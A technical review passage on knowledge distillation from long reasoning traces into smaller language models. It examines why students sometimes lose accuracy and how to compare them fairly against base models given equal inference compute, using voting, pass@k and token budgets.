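A student may also get worse because it hasn't had enough training. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's maths traces, and compared each student's score with its score before that training. After 8,000 traces, accuracy had fallen widely. Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original score, and even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 50% to 45%.

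The larger models recovered quickly. The 14-billion-parameter student was well above its starting point after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student needed 32,000 traces to get slightly ahead of its base model. The two smallest students had only partly recovered after 220,000 traces. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 11%, compared with 14% before training, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, compared with 24%.

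The students picked up the habits of long traces before they showed any benefit. After the first 8,000 traces, the share of the Qwen students' replies containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. Luo, Li and colleagues suggest that students pick up this habit early, write more steps, and make more mistakes. As in Sun and colleagues' geometry problem, the risk of error compounds with each step. A model that gets 99% of steps right and never corrects an error has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only a 55% chance of completing 60.

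Luo, Li and colleagues tested the idea on 400 randomly generated arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which need almost no mathematical knowledge. After training on 8,000 traces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's answers had grown from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy had dropped by 30%. Most models showed the same pattern, and accuracy recovered gradually with more traces.

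Multiplying the risks ignores the fact that checking is meant to catch mistakes. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH500 when it reached 66%, so long answers aren't harmful in themselves. With further training, the students used the length better. After 8,000 traces, a student would restate an equation several times and repeat the same mistake, whereas after 64,000 its checks more often served a purpose.

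The temporary loss is hard to reconcile with pure elicitation, because traces that only brought out an existing ability shouldn't first make a model worse at simple arithmetic. A study using only a few thousand long traces may also test its students when their performance is lowest, as Ren and colleagues found when they tested a student early in training. The two smallest models' failure to recover is consistent with a capacity limit, but Luo, Li and colleagues stopped at 220,000 traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether those models needed more parameters or just more training.

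### Qwen and Llama students

Model size alone does not determine how much a base model gains from the same traces. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after training on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 80.0% to 85.3% on MATH500, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model fell from 68.0% to 65.3%.

Neither change is large for a test of 500 problems, but the models' answers differed greatly in length. The Llama student averaged 12,697 tokens per problem and the Qwen student 3,702. When the researchers removed repeated approaches from the traces and trained again, the Llama student's answers shrank to an average of 2,889 tokens and its score rose to 69.7%, slightly above its starting score. Repetition seems to have caused much of the Llama student's trouble, and a lack of parameters could hardly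 explain that repetition, since the model is five times the size of the Qwen student.

Luo, Song and colleagues conclude that QwQ's traces transfer poorly to models outside the Qwen family, to which QwQ belongs. Their own comparison with R1, which is from neither family, casts some doubt on this:

| Base model | MATH500, QwQ traces (%) | MATH500, R1 traces (%) | AIME 2024, QwQ traces (%) | AIME 2024, R1 traces (%) |
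|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.7 | 84.4 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9 | 53.3 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

Each student learned from 6,000 traces. When the teacher was R1, which is outside the Qwen family, the Qwen student's lead grew from 22 points to 31 on MATH500 and from 3 to 12 on AIME. It shrank from 7 points to about 4 on GSM8K, where both students were close to the maximum. This suggests that a shared family style was not the Qwen student's main advantage, since its lead should then have shrunk with R1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's extra training in mathematics and its exposure to MATH500 problems are a simpler explanation for most of the lead.

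Llama models don't always gain less from distillation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with clean traces, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started higher and had less room to improve. A ranking of model families by their gains is therefore hard to interpret without the starting scores.

### Traces in the student's own words

A cleaner test of style keeps the base model and the problems fixed and changes only the source of the solutions. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* used four sets of solutions to the roughly 34,000 problems, out of 100,000, that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved within eight attempts. The first set contains one of Qwen's own correct solutions to each problem. For the second, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repaired Qwen's own solutions with as few changes as possible. For the third, GPT-5.2 wrote new solutions from scratch. The fourth contains the solutions published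 with the problems.

They trained the base model on each set in two ways. One was standard fine-tuning. The other, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the student already gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is that probability and $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The quality scores come from a separate model that rates solutions, and accuracy is the average over five maths tests.

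| Source of the solutions | Quality score | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, dynamic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model itself | 1.47 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| The base model, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Published solutions | 1.78 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.2 from scratch | 1.88 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

With dynamic fine-tuning, the accuracy ranking is the exact reverse of the quality ranking. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the data and the small model. GPT-5.2 tended to compress the notation and drop the spaces and linking words that the small model normally used, so even a careful repair moved the text away from the small model's style.

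However, the training method, dynamic fine-tuning, favours that result because it weights each token by the probability the student assigns to it. A token with a 90% probability counts ninety times as much as one with a 1% probability. Steps from GPT-5.2 that are unlikely under the student model therefore get little weight, whether they differ in spacing or contain a better idea. With standard fine-tuning, GPT-5.2's own solutions were the best of the four by half a point, although its repairs still did worse than the originals.

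The choice of problems also favours the base model's solutions, because the base model had already solved every problem and a stronger teacher could add little except polish. The table has no score for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues got an average of 33.1% from the same model on a similar set of five tests, just by choosing a good prompt. Their settings differed, but all four students from standard fine-tuning scored well below that, so the training may again have harmed all of them to different degrees.

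The study's experiment with corrected solutions in the small model's own style comes closer to isolating the effect of style. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that students trained on these solutions matched or beat students trained on the base model's own solutions, which fits Chandra and colleagues' results with paraphrases. But this time Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model related to the student, wrote the corrections, so the wording may have suited the student partly because of that relationship.

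### What the students' weights retain

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked inside students for the effect of long traces. They blended a reasoning model with a short-answer model from the same family by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{short-answer}}.$$

As $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 1 in six settings, the teacher's solutions became shorter, and at some point the teacher almost entirely stopped writing out its thinking. The researchers used three such pairs of models to teach three small instruction-tuned students: a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and Llama and OLMo models with about 1 billion each. Within each pair, the students of all six teachers trained on the same problems, which all six teachers had solved.

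In 41 of the 54 combinations, the student scored lower on a sample of MATH500 after training than before. This was true in six of the nine student-teacher pairings even when the teacher was the pure short-answer model, so shortening the traces didn't remove the problem. Accuracy did rise as the teachers' solutions got shorter, but mostly because more of the students' answers finished before the token limit.

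Kim, Jung and colleagues found a group of directions that students of the long-thinking teachers shared in their LoRA weights. Removing these directions cut words such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former frequency, and the students wrote short, complete solutions. Adding the directions at double strength to students of the short-answer teachers made the words appear early in the replies, but those students rarely finished a solution.

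None of these edits raised average accuracy above that of the untrained students. In these models, the part of the training that produced long, hesitant traces was largely separable from whatever produces correct answers, so the traces are a clear case of a change in form without a gain in accuracy. In some of the pairings, removing random directions of similar strength had nearly the same effect, so the exact location of that part is uncertain. The method would be a better test of capability if it were applied to a student that had improved, to check whether removing the habits of long traces also removed the improvement.

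### Experiments that separate the explanations

Elicitation, limited capacity and mismatched style predict different results when an evaluator changes one thing at a time:

| Experiment | Elicitation | Limited capacity | Mismatched style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add many more traces | The gain levels off early | Small students stay behind | Scores fall, then recover |
| Use models of equal size, one with more maths training | That model gains more | Both gain about the same | It depends on how each one writes |
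| Rewrite the traces in the base model's style, at the same length | Little change | Little change | A larger gain |

No single explanation so far covers every student. The larger Qwen models' scores fell and then recovered as the number of traces increased, which is consistent with a style mismatch, but the two smallest models stayed behind. The gap was smaller for the maths-trained Qwen model, which suggests that a model's prior knowledge matters. The rewriting experiments support the style explanation, although none of them changed only the style. Limited capacity remains a plausible explanation for models with around a billion parameters or fewer on very long traces, but results on the swapping puzzles show that it doesn't always prevent a student from learning from a teacher.

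If a student's maths score falls after distillation, researchers can also train it briefly on its base model's replies to everyday, non-mathematical questions. If the score recovers, distillation can't have destroyed the ability, because those replies couldn't have taught the mathematics again. A recovery would suggest that the score fell because the student had learned a writing style that doesn't suit it. If the score stays low, distillation probably damaged more than the student's style.

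When the same traces help one base model much more than another, pass@k curves can show what kind of gain the first model made. If the distilled student still solves many more problems than its base model when both get a few hundred attempts per problem, the student has probably gained a new capability, even if the other model learned almost nothing from the same traces.

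## Giving the base model the same inference compute

A distilled student usually writes far more per attempt than the base model, so it uses more inference computation (computation for answering questions rather than for training) even when both models get a few hundred attempts per problem. To find out how much of the student's gain comes from this extra computation, researchers can use a compute-matched baseline, a model given as much inference computation as the student.

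### Counting the computation

To produce one token, a model uses each of its parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition. If it has $N$ parameters and writes $T$ tokens, the answer costs about

$$C \approx 2NT$$

arithmetic operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, an answer of 8,000 tokens costs about 112 trillion operations. The same amount would pay for ten answers of 800 tokens from the same model, or one answer of 4,000 tokens from a model twice the size.

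The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, use a fuller formula that includes it. By their accounting, token number $n$ costs roughly

$$2N + 4ndL,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is their width. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers of width 3,584, attention adds 3.2 billion operations at token 8,000, on top of the 14 billion from the simple rule. At token 32,000 it adds 12.8 billion, which nearly doubles the cost. Over a whole answer of 8,000 tokens, attention adds about 11%, compared with 1% for answers of 800 tokens, so the computation in the long answer would really buy eleven short ones. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also points out that one long chain costs more than several short ones with the same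 total number of tokens.

Two methods that use the same number of operations can still differ in memory use and waiting time. A model has to store results for every earlier token, so longer answers take up more memory. Ten 800-token answers can be generated in parallel, so the user waits for 800 tokens instead of 8,000. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the student s1.1-32B on MATH500. Lengthening one answer took fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy than voting among several answers, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

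An evaluator also has to count the tokens that models actually write. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models with a medium reasoning budget used only 7% to 20% of it on average. Two models with the same budget may therefore use very different numbers of tokens.

### Ten short answers against one long one

Suppose a student writes 8,000 tokens per problem and its base model, which is the same size, writes 800. If we match compute simply by counting tokens, the base model can write ten answers per problem. How much the extra answers help depends on how we choose among them.

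The table shows two invented problems. On each, the base model sometimes gives the correct answer, sometimes makes one common mistake, and otherwise gives wrong answers that are all different. The vote breaks ties at random.

| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct answer on one attempt | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the common mistake | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of some other wrong answer | 20% | 60% |
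| pass@10 | 99.99% | 65% |
| Majority vote among ten answers | 93% | 12% |

The pass@10 figures come from $1 - 0.4^{10}$ and $1 - 0.9^{10}$. The probability that the vote is correct is the sum of the probabilities of every split of ten answers in which the correct answer gets more votes than any other.

If the student solves the easier problem 95% of the time with its single long answer, the base model with voting almost matches it, so extra computation explains nearly all of the gain. If the student solves the harder problem 60% of the time, the base model is slightly ahead on pass@10 but 48 points behind on the vote.

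A pass@10 score assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the ten. This is realistic when a program can check the answers, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. Without a checker, a user who gets ten different answers to a maths problem can't tell which is correct, and so can't reach that 65%. Majority voting needs only the answers themselves, so a buyer could use it without a checker.

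Voting works when the correct answer is the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a standard formula for the chance that a majority of independent answers are correct. If each answer is correct more than half the time, that chance approaches 100% as answers are added. With ten answers that each have a 60% chance of being correct, the chance that at least six are correct is 63%. The vote in the table does much better because the wrong votes are split among different answers. On the harder problem, more samples eventually make voting worse, because the correct answer would get about 10 of 100 votes and the common mistake about 30.

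### Base models that vote

In the few direct comparisons, base models using voting have not matched their students' accuracy. *s1* (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0, and voting over the original model's answers did not match the student's accuracy. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the experiment and reports voting over 2 to 64 answers. Even at only 500 tokens each, 64 answers would total 32,000 tokens, so the base model probably had at least as large a budget as the student.

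Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct up to 256 samples per problem and compared it with the 70-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek made from that same model. The starting model stayed below the student even with all 256 samples, although it was competitive when the budget was very small. Because the Llama model was already instruction-tuned, answer format is less likely to explain the gap. More elaborate methods, such as having the model revise its answers, generally did no better than simple voting.

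They describe the result as a "reasoning floor", a level of accuracy that a model without reasoning training can't rise above no matter how much computation it gets. They attribute the student's advantage to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained this student only by fine-tuning it on traces. The result is therefore good evidence that distillation itself can produce a gain that voting doesn't reproduce.

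The base model's accuracy plateaus because, with enough samples, a vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem, and further samples can't change it. The plateau shows that the most common answer is often wrong, but the correct one may still be among the model's 256 attempts. A user who has a checker may therefore get much higher accuracy from the base model.

*L1* (2025) suggests that training can also increase how much a model gains from majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely improved with voting, while L1-Max, a reasoning model trained to keep its answers short, improved significantly with a similar number of tokens per answer. The comparison doesn't isolate distillation, because L1-Max had been through reinforcement learning, but it does show that a model can gain more from voting without writing longer answers.

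### A 2026 comparison counted in attempts

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compares students with their starting models, but gives both the same number of attempts instead of the same number of tokens. The researchers trained three small Qwen3 models by on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. In the main thinking-mode runs, they first fine-tuned each model on 5,878 short solutions to teach it to reason before answering. Each score below is an average over three maths tests, including AIME 2026.

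| Student's parameters | One attempt, before and after (%) | Earlier attempts that match one new attempt | Attempts cut off at the token limit, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 53.2, 65.1 | 4 | 27, 28 |
| 1.7 billion | 35.8, 39.2 | 2 | 39, 54 |
| 0.6 billion | 23.8, 29.4 | 2 | 39, 63 |

The third column assumes a checker. Before distillation, the smallest model needed only two attempts to solve as many problems as the student solved with one. The student's attempts hit the length limit far more often, so each one probably used more tokens. If they were twice as long, the student would have no advantage over its starting model at equal tokens with a checker.

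The students differ more clearly with voting. With 32 or 48 votes per problem, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% before distillation and 79.2% after, so distillation still helped when both versions used voting. The smallest model scored 40.0% before and 39.8% after. Its single-attempt gain of 5.6 points disappeared, as one would expect if training had mainly concentrated its attempts on the answers it already gave most often.

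The paper also reports that no student solved a larger share of problems in a single attempt than its starting model solved at least once across all its attempts. This comparison favors the starting model, which got up to 48 attempts and a perfect checker. On AIME 2026, the share of problems the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once rose from 40% to 70%, or nine more of the 30 problems, so greater reliability alone doesn't explain its improvement there. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds that on-policy students sometimes keep such a lead as attempts increase and sometimes lose it.

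### Long traces or a larger student?

The same compute can also be used to run a larger model that writes less. Boizard and colleagues tested this alternative by comparing students trained on long traces with students trained on short answers from the same teacher. The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every training prompt with its reasoning mode on and again with it off. The replies with reasoning were typically 5 to 20 times as long. Some of the short answers still included working. In one published example, the short answer to a limit problem shows the working in 1,417 characters, while the version with reasoning takes 11,225.

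The students were base Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained them for one pass on either 1.3 million general prompts or 300,000 maths prompts, then tested them on 18 benchmarks. Three judge models compared each final answer with the reference and voted on whether it was correct, which made the scores less sensitive to layout than scores from a program that searches for a boxed answer.

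At equal size, long traces usually gave higher accuracy than short answers. The table shows accuracy on the 12 main benchmarks after general training, with short answers listed first and long traces second.

| Parameters | General, open-ended (%) | General, multiple-choice (%) | Maths, open-ended (%) | Maths, multiple-choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24.9, 41.3 | 49.6, 43.5 | 17.7, 22.4 | 28.6, 29.9 |
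| 1.5 billion | 37.0, 60.5 | 65.2, 65.0 | 24.1, 43.7 | 41.2, 56.1 |
| 3 billion | 52.2, 64.7 | 72.0, 75.6 | 39.9, 55.4 | 60.3, 70.9 |
| 7 billion | 56.4, 70.4 | 79.1, 84.2 | 45.0, 66.3 | 63.9, 85.7 |
| 14 billion | 66.1, 74.2 | 82.3, 90.4 | 53.6, 74.7 | 76.2, 90.9 |

The reasoning students' advantage mostly disappeared at equal computation. On open-ended maths, the 3-billion-parameter student with long traces scored 1.8 points higher than the 14-billion-parameter student with short answers. Boizard and colleagues report that reasoning students wrote about seven times as many tokens on open-ended tasks, so by the $2NT$ rule the smaller student used about $3 \times 7 / 14 = 1.5$ times the computation. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning replies were 10 to 15 times as long. The 3-billion-parameter student therefore used roughly four to six times the computation of the 7-billion-parameter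 student with short answers, and still scored lower.

Boizard and colleagues conclude that larger students with short answers are usually the better use of computation, and that long traces become competitive only on open-ended tasks and in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Experiments with an NVIDIA teacher and Google's Gemma 3 students gave similar results.

However, their statements about training computation don't fully agree. In one passage, they report that no reasoning student matched a short-answer student with the same training computation at any size tested. In another, they report that reasoning students from 7 billion parameters upward reliably reach the frontier for both training and inference, meaning that no model that uses less computation is as accurate.

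The published scores support the claim about the frontier, at least for the models tested. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning student beat even the 14-billion-parameter short-answer student in all four columns, so no short-answer student that used less compute was as accurate. But the most accurate model in a study is always on the frontier, however much compute it uses, so this is a weak form of success.

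The claim about equal training computation goes beyond the models tested. By the paper's figures, training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning student took 1.6 times as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter short-answer student. If training computation rises in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning student should be compared with a short-answer student of about 50 billion parameters. The largest short-answer student tested had 14 billion, so the comparison depends on extending a fitted curve, and we can't tell from the scores alone which statement is right.

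The study also doesn't measure how much distillation improved the base model, because its baseline was also distilled from the same teacher. It helps a developer choose between two kinds of distillation. To learn whether training on long traces improved a model more than repeated attempts could, the developer would still need to sample several answers from a short-answer student of the same size and take a vote among them.

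When the researchers trained students on a shuffled mix of long traces and short answers, with 25% to 50% long traces, the students improved substantially in maths over those trained only on short answers, while their outputs stayed short. Extra inference compute can't explain that improvement, so the students evidently learned something from the long traces that they could use in short replies.

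The traces could also do harm. After training only on maths, long traces lowered scores on general open-ended tasks at every size compared with short answers:

| Parameters | General, open-ended: short, long (%) | General, multiple-choice: short, long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.8, 8.2 | 45.7, 30.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 50.8, 38.3 | 62.9, 54.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8, 48.6 | 70.0, 69.5 |
| 7 billion | 66.5, 60.4 | 76.5, 83.2 |
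| 14 billion | 70.8, 69.2 | 81.5, 90.3 |

The subject of the training prompts can't explain these differences, because both groups of students saw the same maths problems. Boizard and colleagues attribute the differences to the reasoning format, which seems harder for small models. At 0.5 billion parameters, long traces lowered maths scores too, from 14.5% to 9.2% on open-ended problems. The judges saw only the end of a long reply and counted a missing answer as wrong, so some of the drop may come from replies that never reached an answer. Wrong replies were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, but cutting off long replies early reduced accuracy as well as compute.

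### Skipping the thinking

Another way to equalise computation is to make the student write less. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student normally writes its reasoning in a marked section before giving a solution. They filled that section with a one-sentence claim that the thinking was finished, and the student went straight to the solution, where it could still show some working.

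On two tests of formal proofs, the student did about as well without thinking while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. With or without thinking, it did much better than the instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. On AIME and programming problems, skipping the thinking lowered the student's single-attempt accuracy, but over many attempts it clearly beat the instruction-tuned model. Its training had therefore improved more than just the long thinking section. Length may still explain part of the advantage, because skipping the thinking reduced the student's token use by at most a factor of about five, and it may still have written more than the instruction-tuned model.

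Ma and colleagues then limited both versions of the student to similar numbers of tokens. If a response reached the limit, they forced the student to state a final answer. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the student scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, the student had better single-attempt accuracy with thinking.

The result at 700 tokens is weak evidence about whether the thinking is useful when it can finish. A student that normally writes thousands of tokens has barely started by then and has to answer from an incomplete argument. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) describes the same problem in models whose reasoning and answer share one token limit. Skipping the thinking can also greatly reduce accuracy on harder problems. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.3% on AIME without thinking,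 30.4 points below its usual score, while using 1,156 tokens instead of 7,737.

With many samples, the student without thinking did at least as well under the same limit per answer, as these scores from Ma and colleagues show:

| Test and token limit | Majority vote: thinking, no thinking (%) | Solved at least once: thinking, no thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 43.3, 46.7 | 73.3, 77.3 |
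| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 30.0, 33.3 | 40.0, 53.7 |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 77.5, 77.5 | 92.5, 95.0 |

The voting differences on AIME amount to one problem each, far less than the gap between the two measures. On AIME 2025, the student without thinking produced the correct answer at least once for 53.7% of the problems, but voting selected it for only 33.3%. Only someone who can check the answers could recover the difference of about 20 points.

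### Is using more tokens a capability?

A defender of distillation can object that turning extra computation into correct answers is itself a capability, so matching computation penalises the student for what it has learned. Few of the many models that could write 8,000 tokens about a problem can use them to find a mistake, try another method and arrive at the answer.

An earlier result from Li, Cao and colleagues supports part of this objection. They trained a student on traces with missing steps, and it wrote far more than its base model but was no more accurate. A successful student must therefore have learned to use the extra length.

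An evaluator can test the objection by making the base model write longer outputs. If its accuracy rises to the student's, the base model could already use the extra tokens, and distillation mostly taught it to do so without being told. If its accuracy stays flat, the student has learned to use the extra tokens in a way the base model can't, and the gain counts as a new capability.

Raising the token limit often changes little. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter models could write up to 8,192 tokens, but their accuracy stopped improving at about 275 tokens on GSM8K and 540 on MMLU-Pro. At equal token budgets, debate among several samples scored 0.2 to 9.9 points higher than one long answer, and voting without debate did as well. For models like these, several short answers make a stronger baseline than one long answer.

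Researchers can also force a model to continue through budget forcing, a method introduced in *s1* in which a program blocks the marker that ends the thinking and inserts "Wait". This is a crude intervention, and a base model that doesn't improve under it might do better with another method. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that forcing DeepSeek's students to continue raised their average thinking from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 but lowered their accuracy. The students reopened steps they had already settled and ended up with wrong answers. If even a trained student can't use forced tokens well, a base model's failure to do so is weak evidence that it can't benefit from longer reasoning.

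A fairer test would use practice problems to choose among several methods, such as asking the base model to check its work, showing it long worked examples, or letting it summarise its progress and continue. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a method of the last kind. On an olympiad test, one 256,000-token run of this method gave significantly better results than voting among sixteen shorter runs with the same total.

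Some students don't use their tokens productively either. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the smallest student hadn't learned when to stop, which is part of using a long budget well. The correct value appeared in 24% of its unfinished attempts, about six times as often as chance would predict, but it usually kept writing without presenting that value as the answer.

Internal measurements offer a different kind of evidence. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared six reasoning models, including four of DeepSeek's students, with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. They recorded each model's internal state as it wrote and measured how directly that state moved from its starting point to its end point:

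$$D = \frac{\text{straight-line distance from start to end}}{\text{total distance travelled}}.$$

Longer paths tend to be less direct whatever the model is doing, so the following correlations between problem difficulty and directness control for path length. In programming, the median correlation was 0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others, so harder problems produced more direct paths only in the reasoning models. The difference was smaller in maths (0.05 and −0.11) and almost absent in logic puzzles (0.26 and 0.24). The programming result suggests that the reasoning models do more than run the same process for longer. But a more direct path isn't necessarily better reasoning, and the measurements don't show that the difference caused any gain in accuracy.

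A good comparison reports accuracy over a range of token budgets, since a student may score below the base model at 1,000 tokens and above it at 8,000. *Budget Internalization* (2026) does this for a model trained with RLVR and its base. The evaluator saves each response with its length, then gives credit at a given budget only if the response is correct and was finished within it. This rule works equally well for distilled students. Because it gives no credit to a response one token over budget, the paper also reports scores for the base model when a program stops its reasoning and makes it answer. At budgets large enough for several complete answers, the base model should also be scored by voting among its answers.
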